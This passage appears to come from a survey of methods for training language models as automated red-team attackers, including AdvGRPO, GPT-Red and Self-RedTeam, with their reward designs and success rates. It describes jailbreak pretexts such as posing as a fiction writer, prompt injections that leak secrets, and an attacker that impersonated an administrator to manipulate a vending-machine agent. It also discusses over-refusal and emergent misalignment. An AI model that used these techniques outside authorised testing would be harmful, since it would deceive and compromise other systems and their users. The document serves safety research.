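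| Trained attacker | Messages per attack | Success on AdvBench | Success on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGRPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 72.5% | 69.5% |
| AdvGRPO, Qwen2.5-7B | up to 5 | 90.0% | 84.5% |
| AdvGRPO, Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 1 | 79.1% | 71.0% |
| AdvGRPO, Qwen2.5-14B | 1 | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| AdvGRPO, Qwen2.5-14B | up to 5 | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| SEMA, Qwen2.5-3B | several | 92.3% | 80.5% |
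| SEMA, Qwen2.5-14B | several | 92.5% | 84.5% |

AdvGRPO training raised attackers' success rates by between 31 and 79 percentage points, far more than removing refusals did in the same tests. It also reduced the larger model's advantage. In conversations about AdvBench goals, the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded about twice as often as the 7-billion-parameter model before training, but the two models succeeded equally often afterward.

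GPT-4.1 was both the target and the training judge, so the attacker could have learned to produce replies that GPT-4.1 overrates. The separate classifier also gave high scores, which makes that unlikely to be the main explanation.

AdvGRPO's attacks also worked on models that its attackers had not trained against. These are the results for AdvGRPO and SEMA attackers built from Qwen2.5-14B, with AdvBench first and HarmBench second:

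| Target | AdvGRPO, 1 message | AdvGRPO, up to 5 | SEMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (AdvGRPO's training target) | 79.1% / 79.5% | 90.0% / 91.0% | 92.5% / 84.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 77.5% / 67.5% | 90.8% / 82.0% | 93.3% / 71.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6% / 61.0% | 92.5% / 88.5% | 90.8% / 79.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.1% / 68.5% | 88.3% / 86.0% | 96.6% / 75.5% |

Single messages worked less well on the three new targets than on GPT-4.1, especially for HarmBench goals, even though the new targets are presumably much smaller and might be expected to be easier to attack. The attacker had therefore probably tailored its messages to GPT-4.1 to some degree. Conversations lost much less of their effectiveness, perhaps because the attacker could respond to what each target said.

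SEMA did better than AdvGRPO on AdvBench against three of the four targets, but worse on HarmBench against all four. Both methods trained on AdvBench goals, so Bullwinkel and colleagues take the HarmBench results as a sign that AdvGRPO generalises better to unfamiliar goals. They suggest that SEMA's attacker, which receives no replies during training, memorises approaches that suit the training goals. That explanation fits the results, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

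#### The thriller writer

AdvGRPO's attacker had a success rate of 90%, but its attacks were very similar. By the end of training, it nearly always claimed to be writing a thriller or a crime novel, whatever the goal. A developer who used it to test a model would learn little beyond how the model handles requests from people who say they are writing fiction.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that act on entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words. One adds a bonus when entropy gets too low. It cut the overlap in wording between attacks on the same goal from 0.42 to 0.30, but it also lowered the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. The attacker sometimes took new roles, such as documentary maker or security trainer, but it still posed as a professional with an innocent reason for asking. A slightly larger bonus made its writing incoherent.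 The other kept entropy steady and changed neither the attacks nor their success rate.

An attacker can vary its wording without changing its strategy. GRPO rewards whichever framing works most reliably, and once every rollout in a group uses that framing, the group provides no evidence about whether a different one would also work. The researchers conclude that the attacker needs a reward for new strategies.

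The co-trained defender also did worse than AdvGame's. In tests on a collection of jailbreaks that people had written and shared, attacks on it succeeded 24.0% of the time, down from 39.3% before training, compared with 10.3% for AdvGame's defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the narrow range of attacks in training may be the reason.

### Paying the attacker for variety

OpenAI researchers had already tried rewarding new strategies in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). A language model first wrote thousands of goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for the judge. For the harmless goal of persuading a user to exercise, the question might be whether the text urges daily exercise. The attacker then trained on these goals, with the judge's estimated probability of a "yes" as the reward.

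Varied goals did not guarantee varied tactics. The attacker might ask for a satirical newspaper column about one crime and then for a satirical column about another. So the researchers had it attack the same goal five times in a row, seeing its earlier attempts and earning more for attempts unlike them. To compare attempts, they turned each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and removed the part that reflected the goal. What was left mostly described the style. The diversity reward was

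$$R_{\mathrm{div}}=1-\max_{t<T}\ \mathrm{sim}\left(\phi_{\mathrm{style}}(p_t),\ \phi_{\mathrm{style}}(p_T)\right)$$

where $p_T$ is the new attack, each $p_t$ is an earlier one, and sim measures how similar two embeddings are. Taking the maximum means that copying any one earlier attempt is enough to lose the reward.

They multiplied this reward by three others, for success, for staying fairly close to an example attack, and for brevity. The brevity reward discouraged the attacker from padding its messages with random text, which it had learned to do because the padding made them look more diverse.

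The attacker was about the size of GPT-3.5 and the target was GPT-4 Turbo. The jailbreak results, averaged over ten attempts per goal, were as follows:

| Attacker | Style diversity | Drew a harmful reply | Met the specified goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 0.67 | 1% | not reported |
| Rewarded for harmful replies only | 0.05 | 96% | 0% |
| With an earlier "curiosity" reward for novelty | 0.21 | 69% | 1% |
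| With goal-specific questions | 0.31 | 89% | 15% |
| With repeated attempts and a general diversity reward | 0.38 | 86% | 3% |
| With repeated attempts and the style reward | 0.48 | 79% | 3% |

With the style reward, the attacks were nearly ten times as varied as those of the attacker rewarded only for harm, but their success rate was 17 points lower. The attackers usually elicited something harmful from the target, but the last column shows that they almost never elicited what they had been assigned. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker largely ignored the specific goals.

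The success score probably contributed. For jailbreaks, it was the average of two scores, one from a general classifier of harmful text and one from a question specific to the goal. An attacker that ignored its goal could still earn half the available reward, and the general classifier's score was easier to raise. Multiplying the two scores, as was done with the other terms, would have left such an attacker with almost no reward, although the attacker might then have had too few successes to learn from.

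A second experiment, on prompt injections, measured success only by the goal's question, and the attacker did pursue its goals. When trained with the style reward, it succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for the prompted model. Its style diversity was lower, at 0.62 compared with the prompted model's 0.78.

The results varied widely between training runs. The curiosity reward's 69% is the mean of three runs with a standard deviation of 42 points, so at least one run must have scored far below the mean. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that earlier rewards that compare new attacks with old ones have a related weakness, in that they promote variety at first but lose their effect as training continues.

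Beutel and colleagues trained their attacker from a model that followed instructions but had no safety guardrails. They considered this important because a safety-trained attacker might refuse, but they report no results for one.

### A safety-trained attacker on goals it had never seen

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) deliberately chose an attacker with its safety training intact. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 15 goals, most of them kinds of offensive language, and then tested it on six goals of a different kind, all involving computer code. For three of these, the attacker had to get the target to write a program that relies on a software package that doesn't exist. An outsider could publish malware under the invented name and wait for someone to install it.

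The reward had three levels: 1 for an attack that worked, 0 for one that failed, and −0.2 for an answer from which a program could not extract an attack. The penalty was for bad formatting, but it would also apply to an open refusal, which contains no attack. A harmless message in the right format would earn 0, the same as a real attack that failed.

| Attacker | Success on training goals | Success on unseen goals |
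|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 33.9% | 20.9% |
| Best trained version, chosen on the training goals | 85% | 29.4% |
| Best version trained against Qwen3-8B as the target | not reported | 37.8% |

Training helped on unseen goals, but much less than on familiar ones. The second row is the fairer estimate because the researchers singled out the version in the third row partly for its results on the unseen goals, and the best of several results tends to overstate how well a method works.

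The judge also changed, from a language model with a written rubric for the training goals to pattern-matching programs for the unseen ones. These programs can miss an attack that works in an unexpected way. On some unseen goals, every attacker scored zero because the language model that expanded the goals into instructions had altered them, so the attackers pursued something the programs didn't check for. The low scores therefore understate what the attacker can do by an unknown amount.

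Success on some unseen goals peaked after one pass through the training data, while success on the training goals kept rising until the third pass. The attacker was probably specializing in offensive language. Rewarding diversity sometimes improved both variety and success on unseen goals, but it made training unstable, and some runs collapsed completely.

Padmakumar and colleagues present their result as evidence that safety-trained models can become effective attackers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues' results support this. Qwen3.5-9B is stronger evidence than Qwen3-8B because it refused almost everything at first, while Qwen3-8B already succeeded on a third of the training goals. Neither project trained an attacker with more than 14 billion parameters or compared attackers trained from an ordinary assistant and a helpful-only version of the same model. That comparison would show how much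 the safety training slows the attacker down.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI trained GPT-Red on a far larger scale than any of these, using about as much computing power as it did for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. The company describes this run as the largest published one devoted to safety. GPT-Red trained mainly on prompt injection, with some jailbreaks.

#### One round of training

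Training used self-play, so the attacker and the defenders learned at the same time. As *GPT-Red* describes it, a round goes like this:

1. The program picks a task, such as answering a question from a set of files, and one of several defenders to carry it out.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, perhaps in the body of an email or part of a web page, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to send a password to an outsider.
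3. The attacker drafts attacks and tries them on the defender as often as its budget allows. It then submits one.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns 0.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task.
7. Both models update.

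In step 3, the attacker uses a tool that sends a draft to the defender and returns the defender's reply, often with feedback from judges and the probabilities of the words the defender chose. It also has a terminal, where it can write programs that test many variants at once. This makes the search much more flexible than in PAIR or Tree of Attacks, which follow a fixed search procedure. In one case, GPT-Red worked out a defender's secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers.

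The trials in step 3 don't count towards the reward, so the attacker can fail many times and still be rewarded if the attack it finally submits works.

#### Many defenders at once

OpenAI first tried self-play with a single defender, but the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as AdvGRPO's attacker did. To fix this, OpenAI trained the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses. An attack that works on one defender may fail on another, so the attacker has to probe each one before committing to an attack.

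In an early test with nine frozen defenders, researchers tried the attacks that worked on one against the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each defender separately. Having to beat several defenders encourages diversity less directly than Beutel and colleagues' diversity reward, but the attacker can't satisfy that requirement by changing its wording. Most of the other evidence that GPT-Red's attacks are diverse comes from OpenAI's researchers reading them, and they published no diversity score for comparison.

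Training the defenders alongside the attacker also helped. When OpenAI trained only the attacker, the attacker got better at beating the defender it had practised on, but it did worse against others and was more likely to repeat itself. When both were trained through self-play, later versions of the attacker beat both old and new defenders more often than earlier versions of the attacker had. The attacker apparently gained new skills without losing old ones.

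#### What the attacker may touch

A real attacker can put text on a web page but can't rewrite the defender's instructions or change how its search tool works. GPT-Red can therefore edit only one tool result or a few unimportant files. Without that limit, it would soon learn to win by changing parts of the test that no outsider could reach, and its successes would not be evidence about the defender.

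For jailbreaks, the checks also reject an attack that already contains the forbidden material and only asks for a translation or some other change, because the reply would give the user no new information. This rule deals with the attackers in Bullwinkel and colleagues' work that wrote the forbidden answer themselves. A second rule rejects messages that no real user would plausibly send.

Some questionable attacks still count as successes. One defender was instructed never to output symbols or pictograms, and the attacker asked it to answer in Chinese, which the program checking the rule counted as a violation. Another had to produce correctly formatted data, and the attacker asked for so many nested layers that the defender was likely to get the number of brackets wrong. OpenAI notes that its attackers commonly exploit ambiguous rules in this way. These are failures in some sense, but a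 developer worried about stolen passwords would want them counted separately from password leaks.

#### Against people and against GPT-5.5

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a 2025 public competition in which people tried to plant prompt injections. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. OpenAI reports in its announcement that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers.

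The researchers warn that this doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in general, since people may think of situations or kinds of attack that it would never generate. The competition supplied the scenarios and goals, so it tested only how well each side could carry out an assignment. GPT-Red could also use its tool to practice on the defender and get feedback that an outsider would not normally have.

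Comparison with a frozen GPT-5.5, which was not trained as an attacker, helps separate the effect of the tool from that of the training. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people without the tool and much better with it, so part of the gap between 13% and 84% comes from being able to test attacks before submitting one. GPT-Red did better still, even when both made the same number of tool calls, and it tended to make more.

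A second comparison used ten tasks in which the attacker had to make a coding agent leak data. Both attackers, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red, had the same tools and carried lessons from one task to the next. Over three runs each, they made similar progress on the easier tasks. GPT-5.5 then got stuck on the harder ones, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks that worked. A good prompted model that can test its attacks may be enough for a developer who only wants to find the obvious weaknesses.

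GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a product worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red then attacked that model in the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. This was a fairly demanding test because GPT-Red searched for new attacks instead of replaying old ones. However, GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, and an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself might find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, a selection of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time on GPT-5 and less than 23% on GPT-5.6.

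#### Which GPT-5.5 it started from

GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether this was the ordinary safety-trained assistant or a variant without refusals. The wording suggests the ordinary one, because the paper calls the attacker in its smaller experiments "an internal helpful-only model". This evidence is weak, so GPT-Red doesn't show whether a leading safety-trained assistant will learn to attack as readily as a helpful-only one. Refusals may have been a minor obstacle anyway, because jailbreaks made up less of its training than prompt injections.

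OpenAI also mixed in tasks from its usual training to preserve abilities such as following instructions and being honest, which it evidently thought training only on attacks might erode. It published no test of how GPT-Red behaves outside red-teaming.

#### Kept inside the company

OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally and keeps it separate from the models it deploys, so that those models become more robust from its attacks without learning to write them. This separation would be impossible if one model learned both to attack and to defend. MIT Technology Review reports that OpenAI will not release GPT-Red and doubts that anyone could easily build a model as good. OpenAI's researchers had worked on it for more than a year with enormous computing resources.

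That confidence seems reasonable for an attacker that can break the newest models. It is less reassuring for older or weaker models. Bullwinkel and colleagues reached 90% against GPT-4.1 with four graphics processors and a model anyone can download. Keeping GPT-Red private withholds the strongest known attacker, but the general method is public.

GPT-Red was trained less on conversations, images and jailbreaks than on written prompt injections. It is still weak at attacks that need a back-and-forth with the target, which human attackers manage without much trouble. This gap is substantial because AdvGRPO's attackers did best in conversation. For now, OpenAI still employs human red-teamers, and sometimes gives GPT-Red an attack one of them found so that it can search for variations.

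## One model trained as both attacker and defender

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys. The opposite design uses one set of weights for both attacker and defender, and only the instructions determine which role the model takes. This needs less memory than training two models, and it offers some evidence on whether a model can learn to write attacks without becoming a less safe assistant.

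In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a method called Self-RedTeam to train each of five models as both attacker and defender. Four were ordinary assistants with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The fifth was a Llama model with its refusal behavior removed.

### A round of Self-RedTeam

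1. The program picks a seed prompt, which is either a plainly harmful request or a harmless one that resembles it. One pair asks for a program that deletes government files and a program that reads public ones.
2. The model receives instructions that cast it as a red-teaming assistant and ask it to rewrite the seed. A harmful seed must keep its purpose but become harder to recognise. A harmless seed must look suspicious but stay harmless.
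3. The model reasons in private and writes its attack. The program passes on only the attack.
4. The same model receives the attack as a user's message, with its default system prompt. It again reasons in private before replying.
5. A classifier called WildGuard decides whether the attack was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal.
6. These three labels determine most of the reward for each role, and training updates the shared weights on both.

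In the example of the chatbot guarding the number 4817, the model would first turn a request for the number into the story about the safe. It would then take the chatbot's role and read the story without the reasoning behind it, because that reasoning would reveal the attacker's plan.

Half of the 26,000 seeds go straight to the defender without rewriting, so it also practises on plain requests.

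#### Why harmless seeds matter

The defender gains a reward for a harmless reply and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains a second reward for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses it for doing the reverse. The attacker receives the negative of the defender's total, which makes this part of the game zero-sum. If both rewards are worth 1 point, the main outcomes are:

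| Attack | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Half the seeds are harmless, so a defender that refuses everything averages 1 point per round, while one that can tell harmful seeds from harmless ones averages 2. If all the seeds were harmful, refusing everything would earn the maximum score.

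Both roles also earn a small reward for following the required format, and the attacker earns another for keeping the seed's intent. An attacker that refuses to rewrite a harmful seed tends to miss the intent reward, because its harmless message no longer matches the seed. It also tends to lose to the defender, which can answer the harmless message easily.

#### Separate averages for each role

As in GRPO, training reinforces attempts that score above average. GRPO compares attempts at the same goal, whereas Self-RedTeam compares all the attempts in a batch that belong to the same role:

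$$\hat{A}_P=\frac{A_P-\mu_P}{\sigma_P+\epsilon}$$

Here $P$ is the role, attacker or defender, and $A_P$ is an attempt's reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. $\mu_P$ and $\sigma_P$ are the mean and standard deviation of $A_P$ for that role only.

If the defender's average reward is +1.5 and the attacker's is −1.5, an attack that earns 0 is unusually good. But the average over both roles is also 0, so a shared average would give that attack no credit, while reinforcing most of what the defender wrote, good or bad. With separate averages, the attack is 1.5 points above the attacker's average. Liu and colleagues found that using separate averages was critical for training one model on opposite rewards.

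#### Ordinary conversation data

Training on the game alone made the models worse at ordinary conversation. Liu and colleagues could counter this by mixing in 30,000 examples of harmless prompts. The original model wrote the answers to these prompts, then wrote reasoning that might have led to them. The table below shows the effect for Qwen2.5-14B. The first three columns give attack success rates on disguised harmful prompts, and the last gives a conversation score, which is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to a stronger model's.

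| Version of Qwen2.5-14B | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 36.9% |
| Trained only as defender, with conversation data | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 35.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 21.0% |
| Self-play, with conversation data | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 38.1% |

The conversation data restored the model's conversational ability but reduced the safety gain. Liu and colleagues use the version in the last row for their main results.

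Private reasoning had different effects in the two model families. Without it, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen was about as safe and kept its conversation score even with no added data. But Llama 3.1 8B answered only 52.8% of harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, compared with 93.6% when it used private reasoning and conversation data.

### The equilibrium theorem

Liu and colleagues justify the design with a theorem from game theory. Under the theorem, the defender gives a safe reply to every possible prompt if it and the attacker reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. For the theorem, they assume that an unsafe reply scores −1, a safe reply at least 0 and an outright refusal exactly 0.

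To prove this, suppose the chatbot at equilibrium would still reveal 4817 in reply to a particular story. The attacker could force the chatbot's average score down to −1 by sending that story every time, so at equilibrium the chatbot's average score must already be −1 or lower. But the chatbot could raise its score to 0 by refusing everything, so it would have a reason to change its strategy, which contradicts the assumption that the game is at equilibrium.

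The theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't show that training reaches one, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The proof depends on the attacker finding the story that works, but the real attacker is a fairly small model trained for about 200 steps, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. The proof also assumes that each player can change its strategy alone, but an update to the shared weights can change both.

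An answer is "safe" here if the reward model classifies it as safe. If WildGuard regularly misses some kind of harmful answer, the defender could reach equilibrium and still give answers of that kind.

The rewards used in training also differ from those in the theorem. A harmful reply to a harmless prompt loses one point for harm but gains one for not refusing. If the two rewards count equally, the reply scores 0, the same as a refusal, but the theorem requires it to score −1. Liu and colleagues treat the extra rewards for format and faithfulness as limits on which strategies are allowed. The guarantee then covers only attackers that stay within those limits, which a hostile outsider doesn't have to do.

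During training, the defender gave harmless replies to nearly all of its own attacker's prompts. Yet disguised requests from the public WildJailbreak collection succeeded against the four trained assistants 21% to 54% of the time.

### How much safer the models became

Liu and colleagues report that Self-RedTeam improved the safety of ordinary assistants by up to 95%. This figure seems to come from Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain harmful requests in one benchmark, where the share of requests that succeeded fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. For disguised requests, which are the point of red-teaming, the success rate fell by 33% to 68% across the four assistants.

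New attacks written for each trained model were a harder test. PAIR's success rate against the Qwen models fell by 39% to 51%. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several messages, still succeeded 62% to 80% of the time, down from 76% to 88% before training. Self-RedTeam uses only single messages in training, which may be why it helped less against X-Teaming.

The learning attacker seems to have helped, since self-play beat defender-only training on WildJailbreak by 13 points for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. Part of that lead may have come from extra training, because self-play added 50% more training samples. The training seeds also came from WildJailbreak, so that benchmark may favour self-play. The advantage shrank on the other tests of disguised requests, and for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, defender-only training did slightly better on HarmBench and DAN.

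Self-play also produced attacks 17.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained alone against a fixed defender. They were only about 4% more diverse than those of an untrained Llama with its refusals removed, so self-play mostly prevented the loss of variety that attacker training usually causes. When GPT-4o sorted about 250 attacks from each method by tactic, 86.3% of those from the attacker trained alone placed the request in a detailed story or setting, much like the thriller writer that AdvGRPO produced. No tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacks.

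### Three sets of scores for one model

Self-RedTeam looks much less successful in the AdvGRPO paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues, which takes Self-RedTeam's scores from the AdvGame paper by Paulus and colleagues. Paulus and colleagues had tested the published Qwen2.5-7B version. All three papers give figures for Qwen2.5-7B before and after training. Lower is better on the first two benchmarks. XSTest measures how many harmless but alarming-sounding requests the model answers, so higher is better.

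| Benchmark | Liu and colleagues | Paulus and colleagues | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 27.8% → 16.1% | 31.6% → 16.8% | 18.8% → 16.8% |
| WildJailbreak | 86.4% → 48.9% | 69.6% → 41.1% | 85.9% → 41.1% |
| XSTest | 94.8% → 96.0% | 82.4% → 82.8% | 95.6% → 82.8% |

In the last column, the scores before and after Self-RedTeam training probably come from different tests, so training may not explain why HarmBench barely improves and the model refuses many more harmless requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues copied the scores after training from Paulus and colleagues. Their scores for the original model don't match that source, so they apparently measured that model themselves. They used each benchmark's recommended classifier, whereas Paulus and colleagues had GPT-4o judge harm instead of refusal.

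The first two columns each use a single set-up throughout. In both, Self-RedTeam cut successful attacks by between 41% and 47% and left XSTest scores almost unchanged. The apparent 13-point drop in XSTest therefore probably comes from combining two sets of measurements.

The papers disagree about DAN, a set of jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules. Liu and colleagues found that its success rate fell from 39.0% to 22.2%, while Paulus and colleagues measured 36.3% before and after training. They also disagree about how much ability Llama 3.1 8B lost. Its conversation score fell from 24.7% to 21.4% in the original paper, but from 29.9% to 13.1% when Paulus and colleagues ran the public training code. The method may be harder to reproduce than the original results suggest.

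### Be Your Own Red Teamer

In January 2026, a second group published a similar method, Safety Self-Play. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, also have one model write a jailbreak and then reply to it. A judge scores the reply from 1, a refusal or safe redirection, to 5, full compliance. If the score is $S$, the rewards are

$$r_{\mathrm{att}}=\frac{S-1}{4},\qquad r_{\mathrm{def}}=\frac{5-S}{4}.$$

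They always add up to 1, so whatever one role gains, the other loses.

The main addition is a memory of past failures. When an attack fails badly, the program stores its goal, and when a defence fails badly, it stores the attack. It later replays the stored items with the highest value of

$$(1-\bar{r}_i)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}$$

where $\bar{r}_i$ is the latest reward on item $i$, $n_i$ is how often the program has replayed it, $N$ is the number of items stored and $c$ is a constant. The first part favours items the model still handles badly, and the second favours those it has rarely revisited. If the story about the safe had once worked on the chatbot, the program would keep returning to it until the chatbot reliably protected the number.

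Safety Self-Play cut PAIR's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B from 80.4% to 2.4%, and Tree of Attacks' from 75.1% to 1.4%. The tests were very different from Self-RedTeam's, which may partly explain why these results look far better. Success rates vary between test setups even for the same untrained model, against which PAIR succeeded 30.5% of the time in Liu and colleagues' tests and 45.0% in those of Paulus and colleagues. Safety Self-Play's lead over its closest rival, ACE-Safety, was also small, and on Vicuna-7B ACE-Safety did slightly better against three of the six attacks.

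All 5,000 training goals were harmful, and the defender's reward has no term for answering harmless requests. A model that refused everything would earn the maximum defender reward, so readers need a test of over-refusal to interpret the low attack success rates.

### Training two models instead

AdvGame uses separate weights for the attacker and defender. Paulus and colleagues argue that shared weights mix up the two objectives and may make the attacker more likely to refuse. They also reject a zero-sum reward. If the attacker gained whatever the defender lost, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which neither answers the request usefully nor declines it well.

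In AdvGame, the attacker tries to make the defender mistake harmful requests for harmless ones, or the reverse. It wins on a harmful seed when the defender complies and on a harmless seed when the defender avoids answering. The defender learns to respond to harmful requests with safe information on a related subject.

The AdvGame defender built from Qwen2.5-7B did much better than Self-RedTeam's on most tests:

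| Attack success rate | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| PAIR | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| Tree of Attacks | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 23.4% | 25.3% |

The methods differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that two models are better than one. AdvGame's judge compares two replies instead of scoring each alone. When it scored each reply alone, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 30.8%, compared with 8.5% for the full method. AdvGame also generates its training attacks and replies from a moving average of each model's recent weights, which makes training steadier. Without that average, the rate rose from 8.5% to 49.5%, which is worse than Self-RedTeam's result even though the attacker and defender still had separate weights.

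AdvGame also used far more computing power, running 16 GPUs for up to 48 hours, compared with four GPUs of the same type for two to four hours in Self-RedTeam. A fair test would merge AdvGame's two models into one and keep everything else the same.

### Whether learning to attack made the assistant less safe

In Self-RedTeam, the same weights wrote attacks under one set of instructions and refused harmful requests more often under another. This is evidence against the view of Paulus and colleagues that a model able to write attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender. The four ordinary assistants also lost little general knowledge.

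On most tests of harmful requests, self-play made Qwen2.5-14B a safer defender than defender-only training did. This comparison gives the best indication of how the attacking role affected the defender, and it suggests that learning to attack did not erode the model's refusals.

However, training also rewarded the defender for safe replies throughout. If practice at attacking made the model more willing to do harm, that reward could have corrected this before anyone measured it. The results therefore show that one model can learn both roles together, but not what happens to an assistant trained only as an attacker.

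Liu and colleagues could have tested this with the attacker-only models they trained for comparison, but the paper and its appendices report only the attacks those models wrote, not how the models performed as defenders. Giving such a model its ordinary instructions and running the same safety benchmarks would separate the effect of learning to attack from that of learning to defend.

There is some evidence of behaviour spreading in the other direction, from defender to attacker. After self-play, Llama 3.1 8B refused 25.3% of requests to write attacks, while the Qwen models refused about 0.1%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Llama's existing tendency to refuse carrying over into the attacking role. One saved version of the model even refused to rewrite a harmless question about the rise of the Khmer Rouge.

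The refusal-removed Llama also refused 7.2% of attack requests after self-play. It had started with almost no refusals, so it may have learned to refuse as a defender and then done the same as an attacker. Liu and colleagues don't report its attack-refusal rate before training, so this explanation is uncertain.

The models learned from two distinct sets of instructions, one for attacking and one for defending, and no test mixed them. In use, they might be mixed. A user might ask the assistant, under its default system prompt, to reword a jailbreak for a test of their company's chatbot. A web page might contain the attacker's instructions, or a system prompt might assign the red-teaming role while the user asks for help with a tax return. Depending on which cues it learned to rely on, the model might attack when it should refuse, or carry some of the attacker's behavior into an ordinary task.

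Liu and colleagues warn that the attacking role needs extra protection. They suggest adding a system instruction to refuse requests that resemble their attack template, running a separate safety classifier while the model writes, and restricting access to the trained weights. A company that deployed such a model to the public would have to prevent users from using the attacker trained into the same weights as the assistant.

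## Whether trained attackers behave harmfully outside red-teaming

Self-RedTeam rewarded its models for safe replies while they learned to attack, so its results can't isolate the effect of learning to attack. Most trained attackers get no such reward. They are trained to get other models to misbehave, and someone may later use the same weights for different work. GPT-Red also has a terminal for running code, so it could do damage even if it never talked to the public.

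### Three possible outcomes

In the best case, an attacker uses the skill only when its instructions make it a red-teamer. One that learned to extract the number 4817 would write its story about the safe in that role, but in any other conversation it would answer and refuse as it did before training.

Training could instead weaken the model's refusals everywhere. If an ordinary user asked how to get into a stranger's phone, the model would explain how. It would still do harm only when asked, much like a helpful-only model, so a user who asked for a recipe would get a safe one.

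In the worst case, training a model to attack shifts it broadly towards harmful aims, and it does harm that nobody asked for. It might give a parent dangerous medical advice, or hide a flaw in code it was asked to repair. This would be emergent misalignment caused by training on the narrow task of red-teaming.

A developer can accept lost refusals in a model that only approved testers can reach, but could not safely give a model with harmful aims unsupervised access to a terminal. A single safety score would mix the two, so *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports refusals separately from misalignment, along with general ability and coherence. It measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour before and after training, and pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one. Without the measurement before training, a tester might blame attacker training for a flaw the model already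 had.

### What developers have tested

No published study appears to have tested a trained attacker on anything other than attacking. Padmakumar and colleagues tested theirs with unseen goals and against a target from a different company, Google's Gemma 3 12B, but only in red-teaming runs. OpenAI likewise tested GPT-Red in new scenarios and against new defenders.

OpenAI mixed ordinary tasks into GPT-Red's training, partly to keep the model honest. Dishonesty was a sensible concern, because many of the attacks GPT-Red was rewarded for depended on deceit. It posed as a trusted administrator to get the vending machine to change its prices, and in another type of attack it disguised planted text as the target's own earlier reasoning. But *GPT-Red* reports no evaluation of the model's honesty or alignment outside red-teaming, so outsiders can't tell whether the precaution worked.

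There is slightly more evidence about refusals, but all of it comes from models acting as attackers. The attacker in *ADVERSA* and the Llama model that Liu and colleagues trained by self-play both kept refusing some requests to attack, so attacker training doesn't always eliminate refusals, even in the role where it discourages them most. Qwen3.5-9B did stop refusing to act as an attacker, but Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't report whether it also became more willing to help an ordinary user commit a crime.

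### Harmful work with a legitimate purpose

The indirect evidence starts with *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code that users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. After training, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, rising to 65% when the questions were formatted like the coding tasks.

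Betley and colleagues then built a second training set with the same insecure code but different requests. Users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as showing students on a security course what to avoid. Models trained on this set did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that a stated purpose lets the model produce the code without implying that it means to harm the user.

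This control is the best reason to expect a trained attacker to stay well behaved elsewhere. Like the security teacher's request, a red-teamer's system prompt explains why an honest assistant might write something harmful. The developer has asked for the attack, and nobody deceives the developer.

#### The teaching control, repeated
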